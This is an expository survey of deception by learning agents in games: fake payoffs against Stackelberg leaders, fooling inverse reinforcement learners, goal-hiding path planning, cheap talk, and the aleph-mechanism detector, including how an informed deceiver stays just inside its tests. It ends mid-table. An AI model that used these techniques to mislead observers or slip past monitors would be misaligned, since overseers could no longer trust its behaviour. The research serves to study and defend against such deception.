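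The proof assumes that the leader has only one best action against each of the follower's actions. This is almost always true if the leader's payoffs are random, but it matters in special cases. In one of the paper's examples, the best lie earns the follower 1 if the leader breaks ties in the follower's favour, but no lie with a unique equilibrium earns it more than 0. The assumption isn't always necessary. In the lamp shop example, the shopkeeper earns 0 at either price when the buyer stays away, which violates the assumption, but imitating 0.99 still produces a unique equilibrium.

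### Attackers who pretend to be spiteful

Some of the first results on imitative lies concerned security games, in which a defender commits to guarding each target with some probability, and an attacker sees these probabilities and chooses a target. For example, a park service might use data on past poaching to learn where poachers prefer to hunt, then plan its patrols accordingly.

Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, prove that the attacker's best lie always leads the defender to play its security strategy, whatever the attacker really wants. They give an example with one guard and three targets:

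| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if guarded | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defender's payoff if unguarded | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Attacker's payoff if guarded | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Attacker's payoff if unguarded | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the attacker is honest, the defender guards each target a third of the time. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets and attacks the one the defender prefers, target 3. Each player earns ⅓. If the attacker lies as well as it can, the defender guards target 1 two-thirds of the time, target 2 a third of the time, and target 3 never. The attacker then attacks target 3 and earns 1, while the defender earns 0.

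The attacker would rather draw the guard away from target 1, where an unopposed attack would earn it 2, but the security-value floor rules this out. The defender can guarantee itself −⅓, and it gets at least that much from an attack on target 1 only if the guard is there at least two-thirds of the time. With the guard there two-thirds of the time, the attacker would lose 4/3 on average by attacking target 1.

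The attacker's fake payoffs for targets 1 and 2 are exactly the opposite of the defender's. It also pretends to like target 3 just enough to attack it. A defender who learned these payoffs would think the attacker was intent on causing harm, although it only wanted target 3 left unguarded.

In other Stackelberg games, pretending to be spiteful may not be the best lie. Nguyen and Xu illustrate this with a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. If they both go to the opera, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If they both go to a basketball game, the payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different places, neither gets anything. When the follower is honest, the leader chooses the opera and the follower gets 1. A follower who pretends to be spiteful gets 4/3, but one who pretends to love basketball so much that it would go alone gets 2, because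 the leader then chooses basketball. This lie gives the follower the benefit of a commitment, even though the leader moves first.

Nguyen and Xu also tested more limited lies on randomly generated games. Each fake payoff had to stay within a fixed interval, and in some tests the attacker could lie about only some of the targets. Deception still helped the attacker and hurt the defender on average, and both effects grew when the attacker could tell larger lies or lie about more targets. Their method for finding the best limited lie takes exponential time in the number of targets, but it solved games with 160 targets in about 455 seconds. In the experiments, the defender received the fake payoffs directly, so the results don't show how well an attacker could mislead a real learning algorithm through its behaviour.

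### Learning how to lie

The follower has to know the leader's payoffs to calculate the floor M. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the follower can learn what it needs by telling the leader a series of experimental lies and observing how the leader responds.

Suppose a passer-by will pay the shopkeeper 0.3 for the lamp if the buyer doesn't come, but the buyer doesn't know this. A buyer who claims an outside offer of 0.5 gets a discount half the time. If the buyer claims 0.75, the shopkeeper would have to offer a discount three-quarters of the time to attract the buyer. That would leave the shopkeeper with only 0.25, so the shopkeeper sells to the passer-by instead. The buyer now knows that the highest offer it can usefully claim is between 0.5 and 0.75. If the buyer opens a new account for each claim and keeps halving the range, ten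 accounts are enough to find the limit, 0.7, to within 0.001.

In larger games, the follower has to learn more than a single number. Chen and colleagues' method has four main steps:

1. The follower claims that one of its actions, j, is dominant. The leader commits to its own best response to j, which shows which of its actions it likes best in that case. The follower repeats this for every j.
2. It learns how the leader's payoff from each j varies with the leader's commitment. To do this, it claims payoffs that would make it play j on only one side of a boundary, and moves the boundary until several points on it are equally good for the leader.
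3. It looks for pairs of commitments that the leader values equally although the follower responds to them with different actions. Two such pairs are enough to put the leader's payoffs from both actions on a common scale.
4. It builds a substitute for the leader's payoff table, uses it to test whether each outcome is above the floor, and solves the linear programs from the previous part of this section.

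The follower can't learn the leader's actual payoffs from the leader's choices, and it doesn't need to, because the leader would make the same choices if all its payoffs were multiplied by the same positive number or if the same amount were added to each.

The number of queries is polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the leader's payoffs, so keeping those payoffs secret does not reliably protect against lies. By contrast, Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Peng, Shen, Tang and Zuo that a leader may need exponentially many queries to learn how a follower responds.

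However, the comparison makes the follower's task look easier than it is. Each of the follower's queries presents a complete fake payoff table and a proposed outcome, and asks whether that outcome is an equilibrium. If the leader asks for the follower's preferences directly, as a website does with a profile form, the follower can get an answer quickly. But if the leader has to infer the fake payoffs from behaviour, the follower must act as if each fake table were real until the leader has learned it, which could take exponentially many rounds.

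The method also depends on the leader not suspecting deception. Chen and colleagues assume that the leader thinks each fake payoff table belongs to a different follower, and they point to online services where it is easy to open many accounts. A service that linked the accounts would find a single buyer whose preferences kept changing. They also assume that the follower can ask about a particular equilibrium when there are several. In practice the leader chooses among them, and they leave open whether a follower could still learn the best fake payoffs by observing only the leader's choice.

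Even a leader who suspects imitation has no easy remedy, since Gan and colleagues showed that finding the best countermeasure is NP-hard, even approximately.

### Games that last longer

*Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) extends the theory to games in which the players take turns and can see all previous moves. If the leader can't randomise, the same floor applies, and the follower can bring about any ending that gives the leader at least its security value. In one small example, lying raises the follower's payoff from 3 to 4.

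If the leader can randomise, it is no longer enough for the follower to give the leader its security value. The follower's response must be optimal under the fake payoffs in every part of the tree, which rules out some threats. The follower can still compute its best lie in polynomial time by working through the tree recursively. It also never does worse than against a leader who can't randomise, so being able to randomise doesn't protect the leader.

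These results don't cover Markov games, which have simultaneous moves and random transitions. They also assume that the leader can compute its best commitment for any payoffs it learns. Dibangoye and colleagues showed that this can be NP-hard in a Markov game. A leader that uses an approximate method might respond to a lie in ways the follower doesn't expect.

In repeated games, the follower also has to weigh what it loses by lying now against what it gains later. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) notes that several well-known learning methods for leaders assume a follower who ignores the future. It finds that a leader who starts without information can still learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games. This result is about the average game, so it doesn't rule out large losses in particular games such as the lamp shop.

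Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, calculate how much a leader loses when the follower's ability to lie is limited. One version of their game can be pictured as two people sharing a job. Only the follower knows its size, ζ. The leader does an amount u and the follower does v, and their costs are

leader: (ζ − u − v)² + 2u² + v²
follower: (ζ − u − v)² + v².

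Both agents dislike leaving work undone, but the follower doesn't mind how much the leader does. If the leader knew the size of the job, ζ, it would do a fifth of the job. Since it doesn't, it does an amount of work equal to a fifth of its current estimate, z, and updates z after a noisy measurement of the follower's work. The follower wants the leader to believe the job is five times its real size, because the leader would then do all of it.

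To make the job look bigger, the follower has to do more work than it would otherwise choose. If ζ is 1 and the leader has had time to learn whatever size the follower's behaviour implies, an honest follower does 0.4 and has a cost of 0.32 per round. If it acts as if the job were 15% bigger, it does about 0.46, the leader does 0.23 instead of 0.2, and the follower's cost falls to about 0.308. If it exaggerates by more than about 31%, its cost is higher than if it were honest. Small lies help the follower because, for small exaggerations, the benefit is roughly proportional to the size of the lie, while the harm is proportional to its square.

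Güçlü and colleagues limit the follower's total squared deviation from its honest response over T rounds to a budget C. They measure the leader's *regret*, which is its total extra cost compared with knowing ζ from the start. For followers who choose their lies nearly optimally, the lowest regret that a leader can guarantee grows in proportion to

max{log T, min{C, T}}.

If C is small, the regret grows only as fast as log T, so the leader's average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If C grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the leader keeps losing a fixed amount per round however long it learns. A simple learning rule achieves this rate, and no rule in the broad class studied can improve on it.

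The proof of the lower limit supposes that a leader could accurately distinguish two followers with slightly different jobs. The follower with the smaller job could then add a constant amount to its work and produce exactly the same observations as the other. The more accurately the leader learns from those observations, the more reliably it reaches the false conclusion that the follower wants. Better statistics can't solve this problem, because the two followers behave identically.

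A follower's lies can occasionally help the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader's learning rule is biased and the follower's manipulation moves the leader's estimate back towards the truth. A small manipulation budget then reduces the leader's regret, but a larger one moves the estimate too far and increases the regret.

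## Can an agent that infers rewards from behaviour be fooled?

The leaders in the previous section learned a follower's payoffs from its responses. This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means working out which rewards would explain an agent's actions. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and works out how to act. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a café although the office has free coffee, and so presumably cares a lot about good coffee.

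The Bayesian version generalises the shopkeeper's inference from which item the buyer picked up first. After seeing an action a, the observer updates its prior probability P(r) for each possible reward function r:

P(r | a) ∝ P(a | r) · P(r),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To get P(a | r), it has to assume something about how an agent with rewards r would act. A common assumption is

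P(a | r) ∝ exp(Q_r(a) / T),

where Q_r(a) is the total reward that such an agent can expect after taking a. The temperature T sets how often the agent makes mistakes. If T is close to 0, the agent nearly always takes its best action, and if T is very high, it acts almost at random.

Like the shopkeeper's inference, this formula leaves an opening for an agent that chooses its actions for what an observer will conclude from them.

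### The buyer who feigns interest

Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated a buyer who first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches, then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer has to buy one. For the first fruit, the buyer earns its value minus the distance walked, and for the second, its value minus the price. The two values add up to 10, the two distances add up to 10, and so do the two prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values.

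Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away. The buyer values the orange at 10 and the apple at 0, and nobody makes mistakes. A naive buyer walks to the orange, because 10 − 9 is more than 0 − 1. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer and charges 9 for it. If the buyer takes the apple instead, the seller infers only that the apple is worth at least 1. The seller then maximises its expected income by charging 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange.

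| Buyer's first choice | Gain from first choice | Price of orange | Gain from buying orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Apple | −1 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 4.25 |

In the simulations, buyers who anticipated the seller's inference took the nearer fruit whatever they preferred, as long as it was no more than about two steps away. At longer distances, doing this lost them too much reward, but they still distorted their choices. When the apple was seven steps away, they were more likely than not to choose it only if they valued it above about 7.5, instead of 7. The buyers were maximising their total reward, which included no separate reward for deception.

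The researchers also simulated a seller who knows that buyers do this. This seller learns nothing when a buyer takes an apple one step away, because every buyer would do that, so it charges 5 for each fruit. But it treats a long walk as very strong evidence of a preference. In the example above, the seller's scepticism raises the price of the orange only from 4.75 to 5. The seller no longer draws a false conclusion, but it still doesn't know what the buyer wants.

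A buyer that anticipates this scepticism can do little more. It still has to take the nearby fruit, because the seller would charge a high price if the buyer walked a long way.

### Depth of mentalising

These buyers and sellers differ in how many layers of "what you think I think" they can handle. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced a general model of such agents in 2005, the *interactive partially observable Markov decision process*. In the ordinary version, an agent cannot see the state of its environment and keeps a probability for each possible state. In the interactive version, it also keeps probabilities for the other agent's type, which now includes the other agent's beliefs as well as its rewards. Those beliefs may be about the first agent's beliefs, and so on, so the modeller has to stop the nesting somewhere. The level at which it stops is the agent's *depth of mentalising*:

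| Depth | What the agent assumes about the other | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing | The naive buyer |
| 0 | The other has depth −1 | The trusting seller |
| 1 | The other has depth 0 | The buyer who feigns interest |
| 2 | The other has depth 1 | The sceptical seller |

An agent in this hierarchy cannot correctly model one that reasons a level deeper. The trusting seller's list of possible buyers includes only buyers with no beliefs about sellers. The buyer who feigns interest is not on it, because that buyer has a complete model of the seller, including this list. If the seller added this buyer, the list would be longer than the one in the buyer's model, so the model would no longer describe the seller. Alon and colleagues connect this limit to the paradoxes of self-reference.

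An agent can't use Bayes' rule to discover a type that is missing from its list. The rule multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, so a type with a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the agent sees. This limit applies to agents that model other agents' reasoning only to a fixed depth. It doesn't apply to the fully Bayesian observers of game theory, whose list of types can include liars.

Computation grows exponentially with depth. An agent of depth k that considers |M| models of the other agent at each level has to solve |M|ᵏ planning problems. With ten models, an agent of depth 3 has to solve a thousand. Much of the research therefore stops at depth 2.

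### A stingy sender who seems random

Alon and colleagues studied what a deeper agent can gain in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The receiver has depth 0 and considers three types of sender. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with equal probability and ignores the receiver's replies. The other two are self-interested, and one wants to keep at least 0.1 while the other wants to keep at least 0.5. Both start by offering almost nothing and offer more after a refusal. The receiver should therefore refuse low offers from a self-interested sender until they improve. It should accept whatever a random sender offers, because refusing wouldn't change later offers.

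A sender of depth 1 takes advantage of this. It opens with a fairly generous offer, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its minimum was 0.1, and 70% more if its minimum was 0.5.

It may seem odd that the low offers don't correct the mistake. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, study almost the same game with a temperature of 0.01, which makes the calculation simple. With offers in steps of 0.1, the receiver's model gives these probabilities:

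| Offer | If the sender is random | If the sender is self-interested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in the first round | 0.09 | Less than one in a trillion |
| 0.1 after the receiver accepted an offer | 0.09 | 0.00005 |
| 0 after the receiver accepted an offer | 0.09 | Almost 1 |

An opening offer of 0.3 makes the receiver almost certain that the sender is random. If the sender then offers only 0.1, the receiver's odds in favour of this false belief rise by another factor of 2,000, because any self-interested sender the receiver considers possible would have offered nothing.

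The receiver also draws no conclusion from how repetitive the offers are. A random sender is exactly as likely to offer 0.1 eleven times in a row as to make any other particular series of eleven offers. A person would probably suspect that such a series wasn't random, but Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list, and the series is even less likely under the other types. The receiver could test its belief by refusing an offer and seeing what happens, but the belief gives it no reason to refuse.

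The deception is less complete in a noisier game. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1, the receiver still tended to infer that the sender was random, but with less confidence.

### The cost of reasoning too deeply

A receiver of depth 2 recognises a sender that is only pretending to act randomly. In the same experiments, it deceived senders in turn by refusing low offers as if it had a high minimum, which led some of them to offer more.

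However, a depth-2 receiver assumes that every sender has depth 1, which can also be wrong. It needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a depth-0 receiver, because it first had to rule out that the sender was only pretending to be random. It did worse against simple, self-interested senders. A depth-1 sender would have opened more generously, so the receiver mistook their low offers for random ones and accepted most of them. It never found out that these senders would have offered more after a refusal.

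The receiver failed here because, as with the depth-0 receiver, the sender's true type wasn't on its list; nobody deceived it. Alon and colleagues suggest that an agent of depth k should consider all the lower depths instead of only k − 1. This would prevent the mistake about simple senders, but an agent of depth k + 1 could still deceive the depth-k agent.

### Noticing behaviour that no known type would produce

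An agent may be able to tell that none of its models fits the other agent's behaviour, even if it can't work out what that agent is doing. Alon and colleagues use this idea in a defence called the ℵ-mechanism (aleph-mechanism). After each round, the agent applies two tests to every type on its list.

The *typicality test* checks whether the other agent's actions look like a normal sample of that type's behaviour. If the type's actions don't depend on what happened before, the test compares how often each action has occurred with how often it should occur. An action a passes if

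|F̂(a) − F(a)| ≤ δ · F(a),

where F̂ is the observed frequency, F is the predicted probability, and δ sets the tolerance. If the type's actions depend on earlier rounds, the agent simulates many series of actions and compresses each one with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. It then checks whether the real series shrinks by a typical amount. Eleven identical offers shrink much more than eleven random ones, so this test picks up the repetition that Bayes' rule ignores.

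The *reward test* checks whether the agent has earned about as much as it should have against that type. The agent simulates many games and cuts off a fraction ω of the simulated totals at each end. Its real total passes if it lies within the remaining range, which for ω = 0.1 runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

If a type fails either test, the agent excludes it for the rest of the game. If no types are left, the agent stops using its beliefs and switches to a fixed defensive policy. In a zero-sum game, this policy is its security strategy. In the ultimatum game, the receiver refuses every further offer, so neither player earns anything more.

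This punishment works mainly as a threat, because the depth-1 sender can predict it and changes its offers to avoid it. In the simulations, the sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible total. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

A more equal split doesn't always mean the receiver earns more. With some settings, the receiver earned less than half of what it earned without the defence, because the sender preferred to stop pretending and trigger the punishment. With strict settings, senders that wanted to keep at least 0.5 did not find it worthwhile to pretend at all.

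### False alarms and informed deceivers

The defence can also punish a sender that really is random. Such a sender does not respond to threats, so the receiver gains nothing by refusing its offers. Strict settings often caused the receiver to refuse them anyway.

The settings behind the 40% result show how easily this can happen. They include ω = 0.3, so the receiver's total must lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles if it applies the reward test as the published algorithm states it. Against a truly random sender, the total falls outside that range about 60% of the time at any given check. The receiver repeats the check every round, and a single failure is permanent. Alon and colleagues found that no combination of settings was best against all the senders they tried. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each type fits.

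The deceiving sender also knows exactly how the tests work, which is a demanding condition for any detector. It simulates the tests in advance and stays just inside their limits. The typicality test then does little more than lead the sender to learn a more elaborate disguise. The reward test still limits the damage, because a sender can pass it only by giving the receiver almost as much reward as a random sender would.

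In some games, a deceiver can gain without ever departing from the behaviour of the type it imitates. The lamp buyer in the previous section gained by acting throughout like a buyer with a better offer elsewhere. The shopkeeper saw typical behaviour and earned exactly what it expected, so neither test would have raised an alarm. Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver must depart from the imitated behaviour at some point to gain anything, which is true of the ultimatum game but not of the lamp sale.

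The same problem affects the other game in their paper, a zero-sum game with a hidden payoff table. Chance picks one of two tables, which then applies for 12 rounds. The row player may know which table applies, but the column player doesn't. The players see each other's moves after every round but learn their payoffs only at the end. The numbers are the row player's gains and the column player's losses:

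| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A naive row player that knows the table assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it plays the top row in Table 1, which earns 2 on average, and the bottom row in Table 2. A column player of depth 0 infers the table from this choice and picks the column where it loses nothing, which is the middle one in Table 1 and the left one in Table 2.

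In Table 1, a row player of depth 1 can play the bottom row to suggest that the rewards are those in Table 2. The column player then picks the left column and loses 4. In the simulations, the average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points, out of a possible 8. A column player who ignored the row player's moves and always picked the right column would never lose more than 2 in a round, so inferring rewards from behaviour can leave the column player worse off than learning nothing.

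Alon and colleagues tested the defence in this game, but they gave it to the row player instead of this victim. The row player faced a depth-2 column player, which recognises the bluff and picks the right column, so a row player that bluffs loses 2. A row player with the defence detected that a depth-0 column player would not keep picking that column. It switched to its security strategy, the top row in Table 1, and both players then earned 0.

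The test therefore shows that the defence can protect a deceiver from a cleverer opponent, but not that it can protect a column player of depth 0. Once that player has settled on the left column in Table 1, the row player earns 4 from either row, so it loses nothing by playing the bottom row in all 12 rounds. A naive row player would do the same in Table 2, so the typicality test wouldn't flag it. The reward test can't help either, because the payoffs stay hidden until the game is over.

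### Plans that hide a reward function

Some agents aim only to keep an observer from working out their goal. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) gives the example of a commander whose enemy could ambush the troops if it knew their destination. The survey *AI Deception* describes hiding a goal in this way as the dual problem of inverse reinforcement learning, since the agent acts to make the inference fail.

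Lewis and Miller build on a method from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*. The agent has a list of candidate reward functions, one of them real. It assumes that the observer judges each candidate r by how much reward the agent has sacrificed if r is its true goal:

Δ_r = Σ [Q_r(s, a) − max_{a′} Q_r(s, a′)],
P(r | actions so far) ∝ exp(Δ_r) · P(r).

The sum covers every step so far. Δ_r is 0 if every action was optimal for r, and negative otherwise. The agent measures ambiguity by the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r), which is highest when all candidates seem equally likely. Suppose there are two possible destinations with equal priors. If the route so far is optimal for one and loses 1 unit of reward for the other, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy is 0.84 bits out of a maximum of 1. At each step, the agent discards actions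 that make too little progress towards its real goal, then picks the most ambiguous of the rest.

This approach hides the truth more than it plants a false belief, so it is a borderline case of deception here. In Lewis and Miller's simulations, the agent's routes had only about 1.1 times the path cost of the best ones. In another test, a pirate tried to guess the agent's destination and get there first. The pirate caught the ambiguous agent in 54.0% of trials and an honest agent in 64.5%. The benefit was small because ambiguity often slowed the agent without sending the pirate the wrong way. Sometimes the pirate became less sure of the real goal but still headed for it, and sometimes the false goal was on the way to the real one.

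An agent can also head for a decoy. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, call this exaggeration. In each state, their agent pays a cost of

1 + P(true goal) − P(most likely decoy),

where the probabilities are the observer's. The cost is 0 when the observer is certain of a decoy and 2 when it is certain of the truth. Linear programs find the route with the lowest total cost among those that reach the true goal as reliably as possible. In a study with 320 people, each participant saw part of a route and guessed the destination. People guessed wrong about ten times as often when the agent used this method as when it took the shortest route.

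Exaggeration takes extra time. In a simulation with real traffic data from Manhattan, the agent had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 80%. With 40 minutes available, it first drove towards the decoy, but with 30 minutes it took the shortest route.

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* gives agents a direct bonus for misleading others, which the buyers who feigned interest did not receive. Its agents play a game in which nobody knows who is on which team. For each action, a deceptive agent estimates the factor ρ by which the action would multiply a Bayesian observer's belief in the agent's true role, and receives a bonus of −log ρ. If the observer's belief would fall to a quarter of its previous value, the bonus is log 4, or about 1.4. Agents trained with this bonus deceived others more effectively and performed better in the game.

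These methods depend on the observer's assumption that agents pursue their goals efficiently. Savas and colleagues show that an observer who expects very inefficient behaviour keeps its initial beliefs about the agent's goal, whatever the agent does. Nobody can mislead such an observer, so their agent takes the shortest route. But the observer also learns nothing about honest agents' goals by watching them.

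Lewis and Miller's agent also assumes a naive observer, one that doesn't know anyone is trying to fool it. An observer that sees many journeys could discover the deception, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) extends the problem to observers that learn from experience.

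## Does lying still work when the listener expects it?

The rug rumour worked on a shopkeeper who never asked why the buyer was spreading it. A shopkeeper who knows that lamp-lovers gain by passing for rug-lovers should expect them to praise rugs, and should give such praise little weight. Economists have studied this problem for decades. The listeners in their models usually know how common each type is, as Harsanyi's players do, and apply Bayes' rule, so they can allow for lying, unlike the limited-depth observers in the previous section.

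Suppose half of all buyers are lamp-lovers with the same payoffs as before (5 from a discounted lamp and 1 from a full-price one), and half are rug-lovers, whose payoffs are the same with lamps and rugs swapped. Each buyer can say "I like lamps" or "I like rugs" before the shopkeeper chooses which item to discount.

If saying "rugs" made a lamp discount more likely, every buyer who wanted a lamp would say "rugs", and every buyer who wanted a rug would say "lamps". The shopkeeper would then know that anyone who said "rugs" wanted a lamp, and would stop discounting the lamp for them. The same argument rules out the opposite pattern, so in equilibrium the shopkeeper's choice cannot depend on what the buyer says. If the shopkeeper tosses a coin, the buyer earns 3 on average whether it lies or not.

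### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff and the listener cannot check it. In the example, cheap talk is uninformative because each buyer wants the shopkeeper to be wrong about its tastes. When interests conflict less, the listener can learn something. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender then divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth.

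MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the payoffs for the standard example. Let θ measure how much a regular customer wants lamps. The customer knows θ, while the shopkeeper knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After hearing from the customer, the shopkeeper gives a share a of its shelves to lamps. The payoffs are

shopkeeper: −(θ − a)²
customer: −(θ + b − a)².

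The shopkeeper wants the shelves to match the customer's taste, but the customer wants slightly more lamps than their taste calls for. The bias b measures the gap between these two preferences.

Exact reports cannot stay credible under this conflict. If the shopkeeper believed them, the customer would add b to the truth. If the shopkeeper subtracted b to correct for this, the customer would add 2b, and so on. Vague reports can stay credible because the customer can only exaggerate by naming the next range, which may be a bigger exaggeration than the customer wants.

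Let the ranges have boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. A shopkeeper who knows only the range does best by choosing its midpoint. A customer exactly on the boundary tᵢ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring midpoints, so its ideal share, tᵢ + b, must lie halfway between them. This gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.05, at most three ranges fit between 0 and 1. They run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the shopkeeper responds with shares of 0.07, 0.3 and 0.73. A customer with θ = 0.4 wants a share of 0.45. It reports the middle range and gets 0.3, because 0.73 is further from 0.45.

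| Bias b | Largest number of ranges | Shopkeeper's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

If there is only one range, the report contains no information. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the customer talks at random and the shopkeeper ignores the report.

In all of these equilibria, the shopkeeper knows less than the customer but never forms a false belief, because it draws the right conclusion from every message. The shopkeeper's caution also hurts the customer. With b = 0.05, the customer's average loss is 0.0184, compared with 0.0025 if it always told the exact truth and the shopkeeper believed it. The customer would gain by committing to honesty in advance, but once it knows θ, it always has an incentive to exaggerate to a shopkeeper who trusts it.

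These results assume that lying carries no direct penalty. At the other extreme, some models let people withhold information but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies the cases in between, where people can lie but doing so directly lowers their payoff. This penalty can let more information reach the listener.

### Listeners who take words literally

People lie less and believe messages more than this theory predicts. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer with a whole-number version of the game. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message from 1 to 5, then the receiver chose a number. The receiver's ideal choice was the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number b higher than the true one.

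With b = 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them, as predicted. With b = 2, the only equilibria are babbling ones, in which the receiver always chooses 3. But senders' messages still rose with the true number, and receivers chose higher numbers after higher messages. Receivers also chose higher numbers than would have been best given how much senders exaggerated, so the lies worked.

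Crawford explains this with levels of reasoning like the depths of mentalising in the previous section, except that they start from honesty. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects to be believed and adds b. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts b, a level-2 sender adds 2b, and so on. Most people in the experiment behaved like one of the first three levels. What they say still contains some truth because they reason only a few steps from honesty.

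A few literal believers are not enough to make lying profitable in the shop, however. Suppose a share m of shopkeepers believe whatever buyers say, the rest know the odds and the buyers' incentives, and buyers cannot tell the two groups apart. If all buyers lie, the informed shopkeepers do the opposite of what they hear. A lamp-lover then earns

1 + 4m by saying "rugs", and
5 − 4m by saying "lamps".

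Lying benefits buyers only if m is above ½. At m = 0.7, a lying buyer earns 3.8 on average, the believers earn nothing, and the informed shopkeepers earn 1. If m is below ½, there is an equilibrium in which buyers lie half the time, so their words carry no information. The informed shopkeepers exactly offset the believers' response, so buyers earn 3 whatever they say. The believers earn ½, the same as if they ignored the buyers.

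*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) considers a population in which senders also differ in sophistication. Its example is the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, the Germans concentrated their defences at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford's *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* gives the following payoffs, with the Allies' first. The payoffs exaggerate the real difference between the two targets for clarity.

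| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Since the game is zero-sum, standard theory predicts that the Germans will ignore the fake army. The Allies should attack Calais 40% of the time, the Germans should defend it 60% of the time, and the Allies should earn 0.2 on average. Why, then, did the Germans trust a signal that their enemy could easily fake? And if the Allies expected to be believed, why did they not pretend to be heading for Normandy and win the bigger prize at Calais?

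Most attackers in Crawford's model reason only a few steps and expect their trick to work, so they attack Calais. Those who expect to be believed announce Normandy, and those who expect to be disbelieved announce Calais as a double bluff. A sophisticated defender who knows this defends Calais whatever the attacker announces. A sophisticated attacker therefore attacks Normandy and announces Calais, so that defenders who take the announcement literally will also defend Calais.

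For example, suppose 20% of attackers are sophisticated, and the rest all attack Calais, half after announcing Calais and half after announcing Normandy. If the sophisticated attackers announce Calais and land in Normandy, a defender who hears "Calais" faces a two-thirds chance of an attack there. Defending Calais is best if that chance is above 40%. Suppose also that half of the defenders are believers, 20% do the opposite of what they hear, and 30% are sophisticated. A sophisticated attacker then earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by announcing Calais and landing in Normandy, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by announcing Normandy and attacking Calais. In this example, landing in Normandy is better as long as there are more than half as many sophisticated defenders as believers.

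The sophisticated defenders who lose in Normandy reasoned correctly when they gave an attack on Calais a probability of two-thirds, given the attackers they might have faced. Crawford finds that messages no longer affect the outcome if sophisticated players are common enough on both sides.

Suspicion alone is a poor defence. Crawford also cites the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao has two escape routes. His pursuer Kongming lights campfires along the route where he is waiting. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick to scare him off that route, takes it, and is caught.

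### Building a reputation

Talk loses its value because every type can say the same things for free. Actions can cost some types more than others, and other players can compare them over time. The classic analysis is Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, which starts from a puzzle by Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can share the market or fight a price war. With one choice of numbers, the payoffs in each town are:

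| | Rival | Ordinary chain | Tough chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain shares | ½ | 0 | −1 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | −½ | −1 | 0 |

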